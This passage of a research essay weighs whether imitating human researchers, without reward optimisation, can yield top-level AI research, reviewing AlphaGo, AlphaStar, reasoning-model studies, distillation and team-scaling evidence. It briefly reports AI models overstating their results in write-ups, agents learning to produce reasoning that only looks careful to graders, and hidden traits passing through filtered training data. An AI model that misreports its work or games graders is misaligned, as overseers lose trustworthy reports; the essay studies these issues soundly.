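Venues and citations might reflect what was popular at the time more than what was good. But when Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020, it still chose the correct tier for 46.7% of papers from 2025 or later, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent papers. This is some evidence that much of what the older model learned was more than a passing fashion. It did rate too many papers "exceptional", presumably because competition for the top journals had increased.

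Tong and colleagues' judge also got better at comparing papers by the same researcher and papers on similar topics, so it had learned more than which names and subjects were popular. But they counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, too early to distinguish lasting merit from a two-year fashion. The judge also succeeded at predicting online attention, which suggests that it learned something about popularity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late.

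A more serious problem is that editors and reviewers can be right on average but wrong about the very best work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers that editors and reviewers rated more highly tended to receive more citations. But the journals rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

An early rejection doesn't always make the record wrong. Several economics journals turned down George Akerlof's paper on the market for used cars before a leading one published it, and it later helped him win a Nobel Prize. Gong and colleagues' method would label such a paper correctly, because it uses the journal that finally published the paper. Citations can also correct a journal's mistake, as they did for the 14 medical papers. The record is least useful for an excellent idea that its author abandoned after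 a rejection, because such an idea has neither a journal nor citations.

Wen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using experimental results as labels, but conceptual alignment research has few such results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for empirical AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

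Training on such comparisons might close this gap, given how much the other models gained from a few thousand examples. Alignment researchers have probably already written enough documents for this, but the field lacks reliable labels. Baig and colleagues' method could supply them, though it would take a lot of researchers' time. Discussion and the confidence filter make the labels more consistent, but they probably also remove some cases in which one researcher saw something the others had missed.

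## Can top-level ability be reached without optimising for reward?

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has twice trained a system to imitate human players of a game and then improved it with reward, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the system's ability before and after reward training. Language models are harder to judge because developers usually combine imitation with reward.

### Go and StarCraft

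Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They first trained a network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 57.0% of moves in new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy of the network by having it play earlier versions of itself, making its moves more likely when it won and less likely when it lost. The reward-trained copy beat the original in over 80% of games.

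Search made a much bigger difference. The table gives ratings for versions running on one machine with five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1517 |
| Imitation network with search | 2416 |
| The same, plus a network that estimates who is winning | 2890 |
| Fan Hui, the European champion | 2908 |

The version rated 2416 had no parts trained by reward. It judged a position by using a simpler imitator of human moves to play it out quickly to the end and seeing who won. So imitation and search together supplied about 900 of the 1,370 points between the first row and the third. Search gave Allie a similar kind of gain in chess. A player rated 2416 would still score only about 6% against Fan Hui. The last 470 points came from the network that estimates who is winning, which learned from games the reward-trained copy played against itself.

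Silver and colleagues first trained this network on human games, but it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, the error on new positions fell to 0.234. A research system that had to estimate the prospects of half-finished projects would have far fewer finished projects to learn from than there are games of Go.

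The imitator was better than its reward-trained copy at suggesting moves for the search to examine, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) then dropped human games from training. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, began by playing random moves. It searched ahead in each position, and training adjusted its neural network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. In a sense, the program learned by imitating its own search, but the only standard for a good move was whether it led to a win.

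After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The same kind of network, trained on human moves, predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. So a system can predict experts' moves more accurately than one that has never seen them and still play worse.

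Human data mattered much more in StarCraft II, a war game in which players manage an economy and hundreds of units without seeing everything the opponent does. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent trained on recordings of human games. The imitation-only version had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of players.

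The last stage of the imitator's training used about 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, but its own rating was still about 2,500 points below theirs. Selecting the best demonstrations was therefore not enough to reach those players' level, at least with that network and that many games.

Reward alone would not have been enough either. A strategy in StarCraft can take thousands of correct actions, and an agent acting at random will almost never complete one. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started reinforcement learning from the imitator and penalised the agent for choosing very differently from it. A random series of experiments is likewise very unlikely to produce a discovery. But a research project doesn't produce a win or a loss after about ten minutes, as a game of StarCraft does.

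### Does reward add ability or make it reliable?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in 2025, is the language-model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek trained a base model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

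Some researchers think that the base model could already solve most such problems and merely did so rarely. To test this, they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

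In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, one base model solved all 19 problems that its reward-trained version solved, and four more. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve, but narrows the range of problems they can solve at all.

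Some of the base models' correct answers may be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, a program would get about 64% of problems right at least once, or about 19 of the 30. Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found a valid solution to most of them, so guessing can't explain all the correct answers. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, using another AI model to check the reasoning. Under this stricter test, the reward-trained model kept its lead over its base model on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed.

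Other experiments suggest that training with reward can teach a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model with reward for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks that included logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from a reward-trained teacher, so the experiment didn't compare reward with pure imitation.

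Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, taught a model each function separately, and then rewarded it for applying two in a row correctly. The model could then apply longer chains of functions than it had practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of problem did not produce this ability. This fits the earlier finding that models trained by prediction often fail to learn a general rule for combining facts.

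The best evidence for hidden ability in base models comes from changing how answers are sampled, without any further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which made answers the model already favoured much more likely. Low-temperature sampling can miss such answers because it adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts begin with the token A and all give the same correct proof, while 60% begin with B and divide equally among six different mistakes. Low temperature makes B an even more likely first token. When the fourth power is applied to whole answers, the proof has a weight of 0.4⁴ and the mistakes together have a weight of 6 × 0.1⁴, so the model produces the proof about 98% of the time.

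A language model can write too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
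| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning without using a reward or an answer checker. It takes several times as much computing per answer, and like any voting method, it helps only if the answers the model is most likely to give tend to be right. The "base model" had also learned from more than human writing. Its developers say its pre-training data included a large amount of mathematics written by an earlier Qwen model, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

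The distinction between ability and reliability matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, those attempts would take about 49 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek's whole training corpus. The model could produce the proof in principle, but nobody would ever see it. If training raises the figure to 98% per step, the model succeeds in 13% of attempts. A top researcher's advantage may also come partly from doing ordinary steps far more reliably, and reward training is clearly good at improving reliability.

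### Copying a stronger AI

A developer can avoid using reward on a new model by training it to imitate an already strong one. Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly answers by ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators hardly improved on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, except on tasks that their training examples covered well. They had learned to sound confident and well organised without becoming much more accurate.

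In 2025, two papers reported large gains from training on about 1,000 examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 difficult questions and collected a Google model's full reasoning on each. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or 56.7% when the researchers also made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The Google model scored 60.0%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues used 817 carefully chosen solutions to raise the same Qwen model's score from 16.5% to 57.1% in their own tests.

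Three things had changed since 2023. The teacher models now wrote out their reasoning, including false starts and checks, whereas ChatGPT had given only finished answers. The student models were much stronger to begin with, and the new work concentrated on one kind of problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student already had the mathematical knowledge and learned from the examples how to use it. The choice of examples also mattered, since the *s1* model reached only 36.7% when its 1,000 questions were chosen at random.

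A few exceptional people might be enough to learn from if they can supply the right kind of record. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Wei Du et al., 2025) reports that training a base model on just 20 long solutions from a reasoning model made it outperform a much larger Qwen model that specialised in mathematics. Solutions written by people did not work as well, even with editing and guidance on structure. Perhaps people leave out steps that a model needs to learn from. The human solutions may also have been too few or too unlike the text the base model would naturally produce, so this result doesn't show that human demonstrations can never work.

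A chess network can become very strong by copying a chess engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict Stockfish's evaluations for 10 million games. Without searching ahead, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Allie, which was trained on human moves, reached 2260 without search. So even without search, a network can play far better than one trained on human moves if it has a better teacher and more detailed information about each move.

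The student learns by imitation, but its teacher needed reward to reach that level, so these results don't show that imitating people would have been enough. The safety argument doesn't cover such a student either, because the student copies a machine.

Checking the teacher's outputs for bad behaviour may not fully solve this problem. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists and used them to train a student, which was a copy of the original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. A developer can therefore reduce this risk by starting the student from a different model, though the student would still learn to imitate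 any bad behaviour left visible in the examples.

### New mathematics

AI systems produced top-level mathematics in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, a system that imitated earlier work on the problem would more likely have produced another failed attempt.

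By July 2026, someone had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a map's coordinates are polynomials and its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point) is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. Refuting it requires a polynomial map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place, which is easy to check once someone has written the map down. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

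These results show that AI can exceed what any mathematician had managed on these problems, but they don't show that imitation can do so. OpenAI said in 2024 that its first reasoning model, o1, learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train Claude. Neither company publishes enough detail to tell how much of a given result came from reward, human text or the computing power used when the model was run. No one seems to have published a serious attempt to get a comparable result from a model trained only on human writing.

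Imitation plus search could work without optimising for reward if a proof checker can recognise success and the chance of success per attempt is not too small. In the 100-step example, raising the imitator's reliability from 80% to 90% per step would cut the expected number of attempts from five billion to about 38,000. Better human data could in principle produce that improvement, so optimising for reward may be the most efficient route to some discoveries without being the only one.

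### When checking is slow or impossible

AI models have done less well on research that takes longer to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already learned about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

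This task had a numerical score, so having answers that a computer can check isn't enough for success. The cost of checking also matters. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and got a result from each. If each test of a training method costs $100, that many tests would cost $490 million. Researchers who get only a few dozen results have to choose experiments well, and a model that has practised mostly on problems that are cheap to check may not have learned to do that. One task is limited evidence, though, and the models' scores on it could rise quickly.

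*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on work that no program could score. The agents were given two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own question harshly, but the failures came after the engineering, which is the part of the job that developers can most easily reward.

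The mathematics results support the plan to imitate Bob less than one might hope. They show what models can do when reward is available, but the plan needs models to do comparable work in fields where it isn't, especially conceptual alignment research.

Ability may carry over from one kind of work to another. A model trained to write proofs may be better at finding gaps in an argument about AI safety. But choosing which argument to make still requires a kind of judgement that developers have trouble rewarding and have few good demonstrations of.

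### Learning over months

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model can copy what a person knows and does today, but not the process by which that person becomes an expert over months or years. People's brains change as they learn a new subject, but a language model's weights stay fixed after ordinary training, so anything new has to fit in the text it is reading.

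Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns the video game Breakout through trial and error. Suppose a language model watches the program's moves as the program improves over a million rounds, and developers then freeze the model and ask it to continue. The model may well reproduce the best play it saw. To keep improving like the program, it would have to run the program's learning method internally, including millions of successive changes to the program's weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks a real one could not. In practice, finding out what a learning method will discover requires running it, and the improvement then no longer comes from imitation.

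Byrnes doubts that a model could understand a truly new field from a record of a researcher's thoughts, though his objection isn't about memory for facts. Some models can read 640,000 tokens at once, which is about what a researcher would produce by thinking aloud for a working month. He imagines a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, with textbooks on the subject in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices, and it has only a fixed number of processing steps per token to build up these ideas from the beginning.

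Commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself, so each pass can start from earlier conclusions and a chain of reasoning can run longer than a single pass allows. Byrnes answers that the notes would be as hard to understand as the textbook. This seems too strong in general, since a well-chosen explanation can make a hard idea much easier, and models already solve long problems by writing out intermediate results. It is more plausible for a whole new field, where hundreds of ideas depend on each other.

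The experimental evidence is thin. Some researchers have trained models on the histories of other programs learning, and report that the models learn to learn. Byrnes objects that the models may only have learned the good strategies that appear late in those histories. He proposes cutting off each history while the program is still improving, then testing whether the imitator surpasses anything it saw. A commenter on his essay ran a similar test on a tiny scale, training a small network to imitate a method for choosing among gambling machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network went on learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that an imitator can copy a very simple learning rule, but such a rule involves tracking only a few numbers.

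Cole Wyeth, another safety researcher, replies that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. If today's models can't, he thinks the problem is their design rather than the imitation objective. A future model might be able to update its own weights as it works. Developers could train it on long records of human work, so that it learned to make the updates that best predicted how a person's thinking would develop. Wyeth leans towards thinking that quite small changes to current methods, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, could be enough for continued learning.

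Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if developers already had a family of learning methods that included the human one, and used imitation to find it. He doubts they will get that far without reverse-engineering the brain. If they instead attach some other learning method to an imitator, he says, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the resulting system. He gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind once it begins learning from the game's score.

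The disagreement matters most for long projects. An imitation of Bob as he is today could review drafts, suggest experiments and work for days at a time. But if his value lies in what he will understand after a year on a new problem, a frozen copy may stop improving long before then, and the developer would have to keep retraining it. Using the real Bob's new work for this would preserve the safety argument but limit the copy to his speed. The copy could instead learn from its own work, which avoids that limit, but someone or something would have to decide which of its conclusions are worth learning.

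### Rewarding the way a model reasons

Clymer (2025) proposes a compromise in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*. Critics of automated alignment research say that people can't train an AI to do work they don't know how to do themselves, and that if they try, the AI will repeat their mistakes in a convincing form. Clymer answers that people can train the AI without knowing the right conclusions, as long as they can recognise good ways of reaching them.

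Under a proposal called training for truth-seeking, developers would give agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, so that they don't reward agents for agreeing with them. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and have them debate important decisions. To test the method, developers could exclude everything after 2020 from the training data and see whether the agents forecast better than people or rediscover later results.

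Most of this is reward optimisation, but Clymer also describes a version that uses imitation. Developers would choose some of the most capable and reasonable people from across the range of opinion, train agents to predict what each would do, and let the agents research and debate for a long time. If the imitations were faithful, relying on the agents would be at least as good as relying on the people they imitate. That condition is demanding because it requires records of how these people investigate questions, and the imitations must stay faithful for much longer than the period any of the records covers.

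The reward version needs less data but depends more on the agents' honesty. Like the late o3 snapshot, the agents might learn to produce what graders want to see, which here is reasoning that looks careful but isn't. Clymer accepts that the method fails if agents are seriously misaligned, and says developers would have to rule this out separately.

One commenter pointed out that in hard research, the most troublesome AI work contains subtle errors that take longer to find than the work would take to do oneself. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for such errors would catch them as long as people could identify them during training. Another commenter doubted that the training would carry over from short tasks to long ones, because most progress in AI has relied on frequent feedback.

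The test with data from before 2020 could help settle some of this, and it would work for both versions of the proposal. A developer could train one group of agents to imitate leading researchers and another with rewards for good reasoning, give both the same amount of computing power, and count how many results from 2020 onwards each group found. The test would be difficult to run in alignment because researchers still disagree about which results from those years were important.

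## Can many fast copies of competent researchers replace a few exceptional ones?

If developers can imitate competent researchers but not exceptional ones, they might try to compensate by running many copies. The simplest proposal is to run a million copies of one competent researcher, working together at 100 times human speed. Even if an exceptional researcher achieves as much as a thousand competent ones, the copies would match a thousand exceptional researchers before counting their speed. But this calculation assumes that enough competent work adds up to exceptional work.

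### What speed, numbers and coordination add

Speed shortens the thinking part of a project. Suppose a project requires six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes about two days but the waiting still takes six months, so the project finishes only about twice as fast. A proof in pure mathematics requires no experiments and could take a hundredth of the time. A copy running at this speed would do a century of work in a year, though if Byrnes is right about frozen models, it would stop improving long before the year was over.

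Running more copies lets them try more things at once, but it doesn't shorten a chain of steps that depend on each other. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, whereas a second research team may just repeat the first team's work. He argues that a field can use only so many researchers productively, depending on how well the field's tools let people divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Adding researchers beyond that limit achieves little until the tools improve.

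Coordination keeps copies of a researcher from duplicating each other's work. Suppose 1,000 copies are working on a problem with 1,000 possible approaches. If each copy picks an approach at random, together they will try about 632, so assigning a different approach to each copy would raise the number tried by only 58%. But copies of the same researcher are unlikely to choose at random. If they all prefer the same approach, coordination raises the number tried from one to 1,000, though it can't add an approach that none of them has thought of.

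Copies of an AI researcher should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit.

### How many copies equal one exceptional researcher?

In the Q model, a paper's impact is the researcher's Q multiplied by luck. Suppose the natural logarithm of luck has a standard deviation of 1, and an exceptional researcher's Q is 7.4 times a copy's, a difference of 2 in log units. A result that the exceptional researcher reaches once in 100 papers is 2.33 standard deviations above that researcher's average and 4.33 above the copy's. The copy reaches it only once in about 132,000 papers, so it needs about 1,300 times as many papers.

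A million copies writing five papers each per year would produce about 38 such results a year, the same number as 760 exceptional researchers writing at that rate.

The table shows how many times as many papers a copy needs for different gaps in Q and different kinds of result.

| How often the exceptional researcher gets the result | Q is 2.9 times a copy's | Q is 7.4 times a copy's |
|---|---|---|
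| Once in 10 papers | 11 | 190 |
| Once in 100 papers | 29 | 1,300 |
| Once in 1,000 papers | 61 | 5,600 |

Copies are at the greatest disadvantage on the rarest results, which are the main reason for wanting exceptional researchers. But a 7.4-fold gap is extreme. In the fitted distribution for physicists, the top 1% starts at 2.9 times the median Q, and only about one physicist in 160,000 reaches 7.4 times the median.

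### Shared errors and the problem of recognition

The calculation assumes that each paper's luck is independent of the others'. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Even in large sets of AI proposals, variety has levelled off well below that of human papers.

Suppose half the variance in the logarithm of luck is shared by all the copies' papers. The shared part may help or hurt, but writing more papers doesn't change it. The best of a million independent papers is on average 4.9 standard deviations above the copies' mean. With half the variance shared, the best of a million is on average only 4.9 × √0.5, or 3.4, standard deviations above it. The best of about 2,000 independent papers would be as good on average, and so would the best of about eight papers by the exceptional researcher with a Q 7.4 times as high.

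Trammell makes a similar point about current AI systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the Einsteins would all have had the same biases. He expects that developers will eventually be able to use fine-tuning and continued learning to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Imitating many different people is one way to get more variety. A model trained on all 1,000 researchers who met the odd reading follows it up 5% of the time, so a million copies sampled at temperature 1 would follow it up about 50,000 times. A million copies of one researcher who always blames the instrument would never follow it up, however competent that researcher is. For this purpose, a varied group of ordinary researchers may be better to imitate than one who is slightly above average.

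Someone also has to recognise the rare success, which in the worked example is one paper among 132,000. Reading them all at an hour each would take one person about 66 working years. An automated judge could be faster, but if it mistakenly approved 1% of the ordinary papers, it would approve about 1,300 along with the good one. The same judge would mistakenly approve only about one of the exceptional researcher's 100 papers.

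Having the copies review each other's work might not solve this. If a result is rare because most competent researchers would dismiss the idea behind it, the reviewing copies will probably dismiss it too.

### When a field loses its star

Research on human scientists gives some evidence of how well others can replace an exceptional one. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

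So the stars had made their collaborators more productive, but the collaborators kept over 90% of their output after the stars died. The result doesn't measure what the stars themselves would have discovered if they had lived, which is what the copies would have to replace.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to whole fields after 452 eminent life scientists died early, using similar subfields for comparison. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. Many of them were new to the field and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The paper concludes that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

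This supports the idea that a field can do without a particular exceptional person. But the people who moved it forward were newcomers with different ideas, and some of them may have been exceptional too. A million copies of one researcher would probably resemble the star's collaborators more than the newcomers.

### Bigger teams and harder problems

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier research it built on. If i later works cite only the paper, j cite both the paper and its references, and k cite only the references, its score is

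(i − j)/(i + j + k)

Smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. According to The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, this difference appears even between teams of one and teams of ten. Team size may not be the cause, since people with unusual ideas might prefer to work in small groups or have trouble recruiting more people.

In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends funding many small, largely disconnected projects and accepting that most will fail. A developer could apply this by splitting a million copies into 250,000 teams of four. But disconnected teams could not coordinate to avoid duplicating each other's work, and teams of identical copies might all have the same unusual idea.

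The history of computer chips is better evidence that numbers can substitute for exceptional ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers, and there is no sign that this required 18 times as many exceptional ones.

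However, chip designers had a clear measure of success and could test their designs. The extra researchers also only kept progress going at the old rate. If ideas keep getting harder to find, part of the benefit of a million copies would go to offsetting the added difficulty.

### What happens when AI labour becomes abundant

Current AI agents show what happens when one kind of work takes very little effort, though they aren't pure imitations of competent researchers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

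Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to code), but they worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more software releases. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues think people had become the bottleneck, because they still had to review the code and decide what to release. To measure how strongly this limits output, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Their estimate of 0.25 is very low. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, both starting at 1, it gives

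output = ((AI work⁻³ + human work⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

If human work stays at 1, unlimited AI work raises output by only 26%.

This result applies most directly to plans where copies do the research and people check it. If the copies could also check the work and choose the projects, people would no longer be the bottleneck, though a shortage of experiments or good judgement might become one. The study is also observational, and releases are only a rough measure of useful output.

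*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of copies can be worse than a single agent at checking its own work. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did the whole task, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

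With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing cases, or fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all the models, working alone raised the share of cases caught by 24 points. Adjusting for these differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced that gain to 4 points.

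Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification. So the problem may be fairly easy to fix, although a million copies would need many such arrangements. The evidence comes only from Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and the missing checks explained less of them.

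### Estimates of quantity and quality

Forecasts of AI progress disagree about how much extra labour can achieve, partly because they make different assumptions about substitution. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, considered researchers who spend half their time coding and can suddenly produce eight times as much code. Its formula is

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under this formula, a million times as much code would multiply output by 1,000. In the simplified formula based on Demirer and colleagues' estimate, the same increase would add only 26%. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise says that how much AI speeds up research depends largely on the strength of bottlenecks, along with the share of tasks AI does and how productive it is at them.

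Research taste enters the calculation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In this model, research effort is the number of experiments a project can complete multiplied by the quality of its taste. The default assumption is that useful coding labour grows with the square root of the number of coders working in parallel, so 100 times as many coders count as ten times as much labour. A researcher at the top 0.1% mark has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. (The distribution of Q among physicists gives a similar ratio of about 4.1, though for citations.)

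If coding were the only constraint on experiments, a team with median taste would need about 14 times as many coders (3.7²) to match a team with top taste. But experiments also need computing power. The forecasters' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. Near the bottom of that range, no number of coders could make up for a 3.7-fold difference in taste, while near the top, more coders easily could. The forecasters say many of their figures are intuitive guesses, so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for estimating it.

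METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast of what existing trends can do without superhuman taste. Most of its simulations predict 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. That increase comes partly from more computing power and better algorithms, so it isn't an estimate of what more copies of the same researcher would achieve.

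Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an example of how taste becomes valuable when the number of experiments is limited. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher chooses ten that produce two insights, and a superstar chooses ten that produce three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they would all choose the same experiments.

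Epoch AI also warns that a huge difference in pay doesn't imply a huge difference in ability. Leading AI researchers can earn more than ten times as much as their colleagues. But a small improvement in a product with almost a billion users is worth a lot of money, so a company might pay far more for someone only slightly better. If the difference in ability is small, copies of a competent researcher would have a smaller disadvantage to overcome.

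### More copies or better ones?

Even on problems with clear scores, the benefit of adding more agents of the same ability may soon run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only a share λ on the lower branches. The share of apples remaining is

λe^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

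where h and a are the amounts of human and agent effort, each multiplied by how quickly that effort finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and people do nothing. With a = 2, 48% of the apples remain. Doubling the number of agents reduces this to 41%, but even ten times the original number leaves 40%. A better model that could reach 80% of the apples would leave 31% with the original amount of effort, so this improvement in the imitation helps more than any number of extra copies.

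The model fits some evidence from early 2026. Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 of them worked, and together they reduced the training time by about 11%. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, people contributed a new training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%, while two AI contributions saved about 1% each. Newer AI models have since done much harder work, including disproving Erdős's conjecture in May. This is consistent with the model's prediction that progress jumps when a more capable agent arrives.

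### Where numbers are enough

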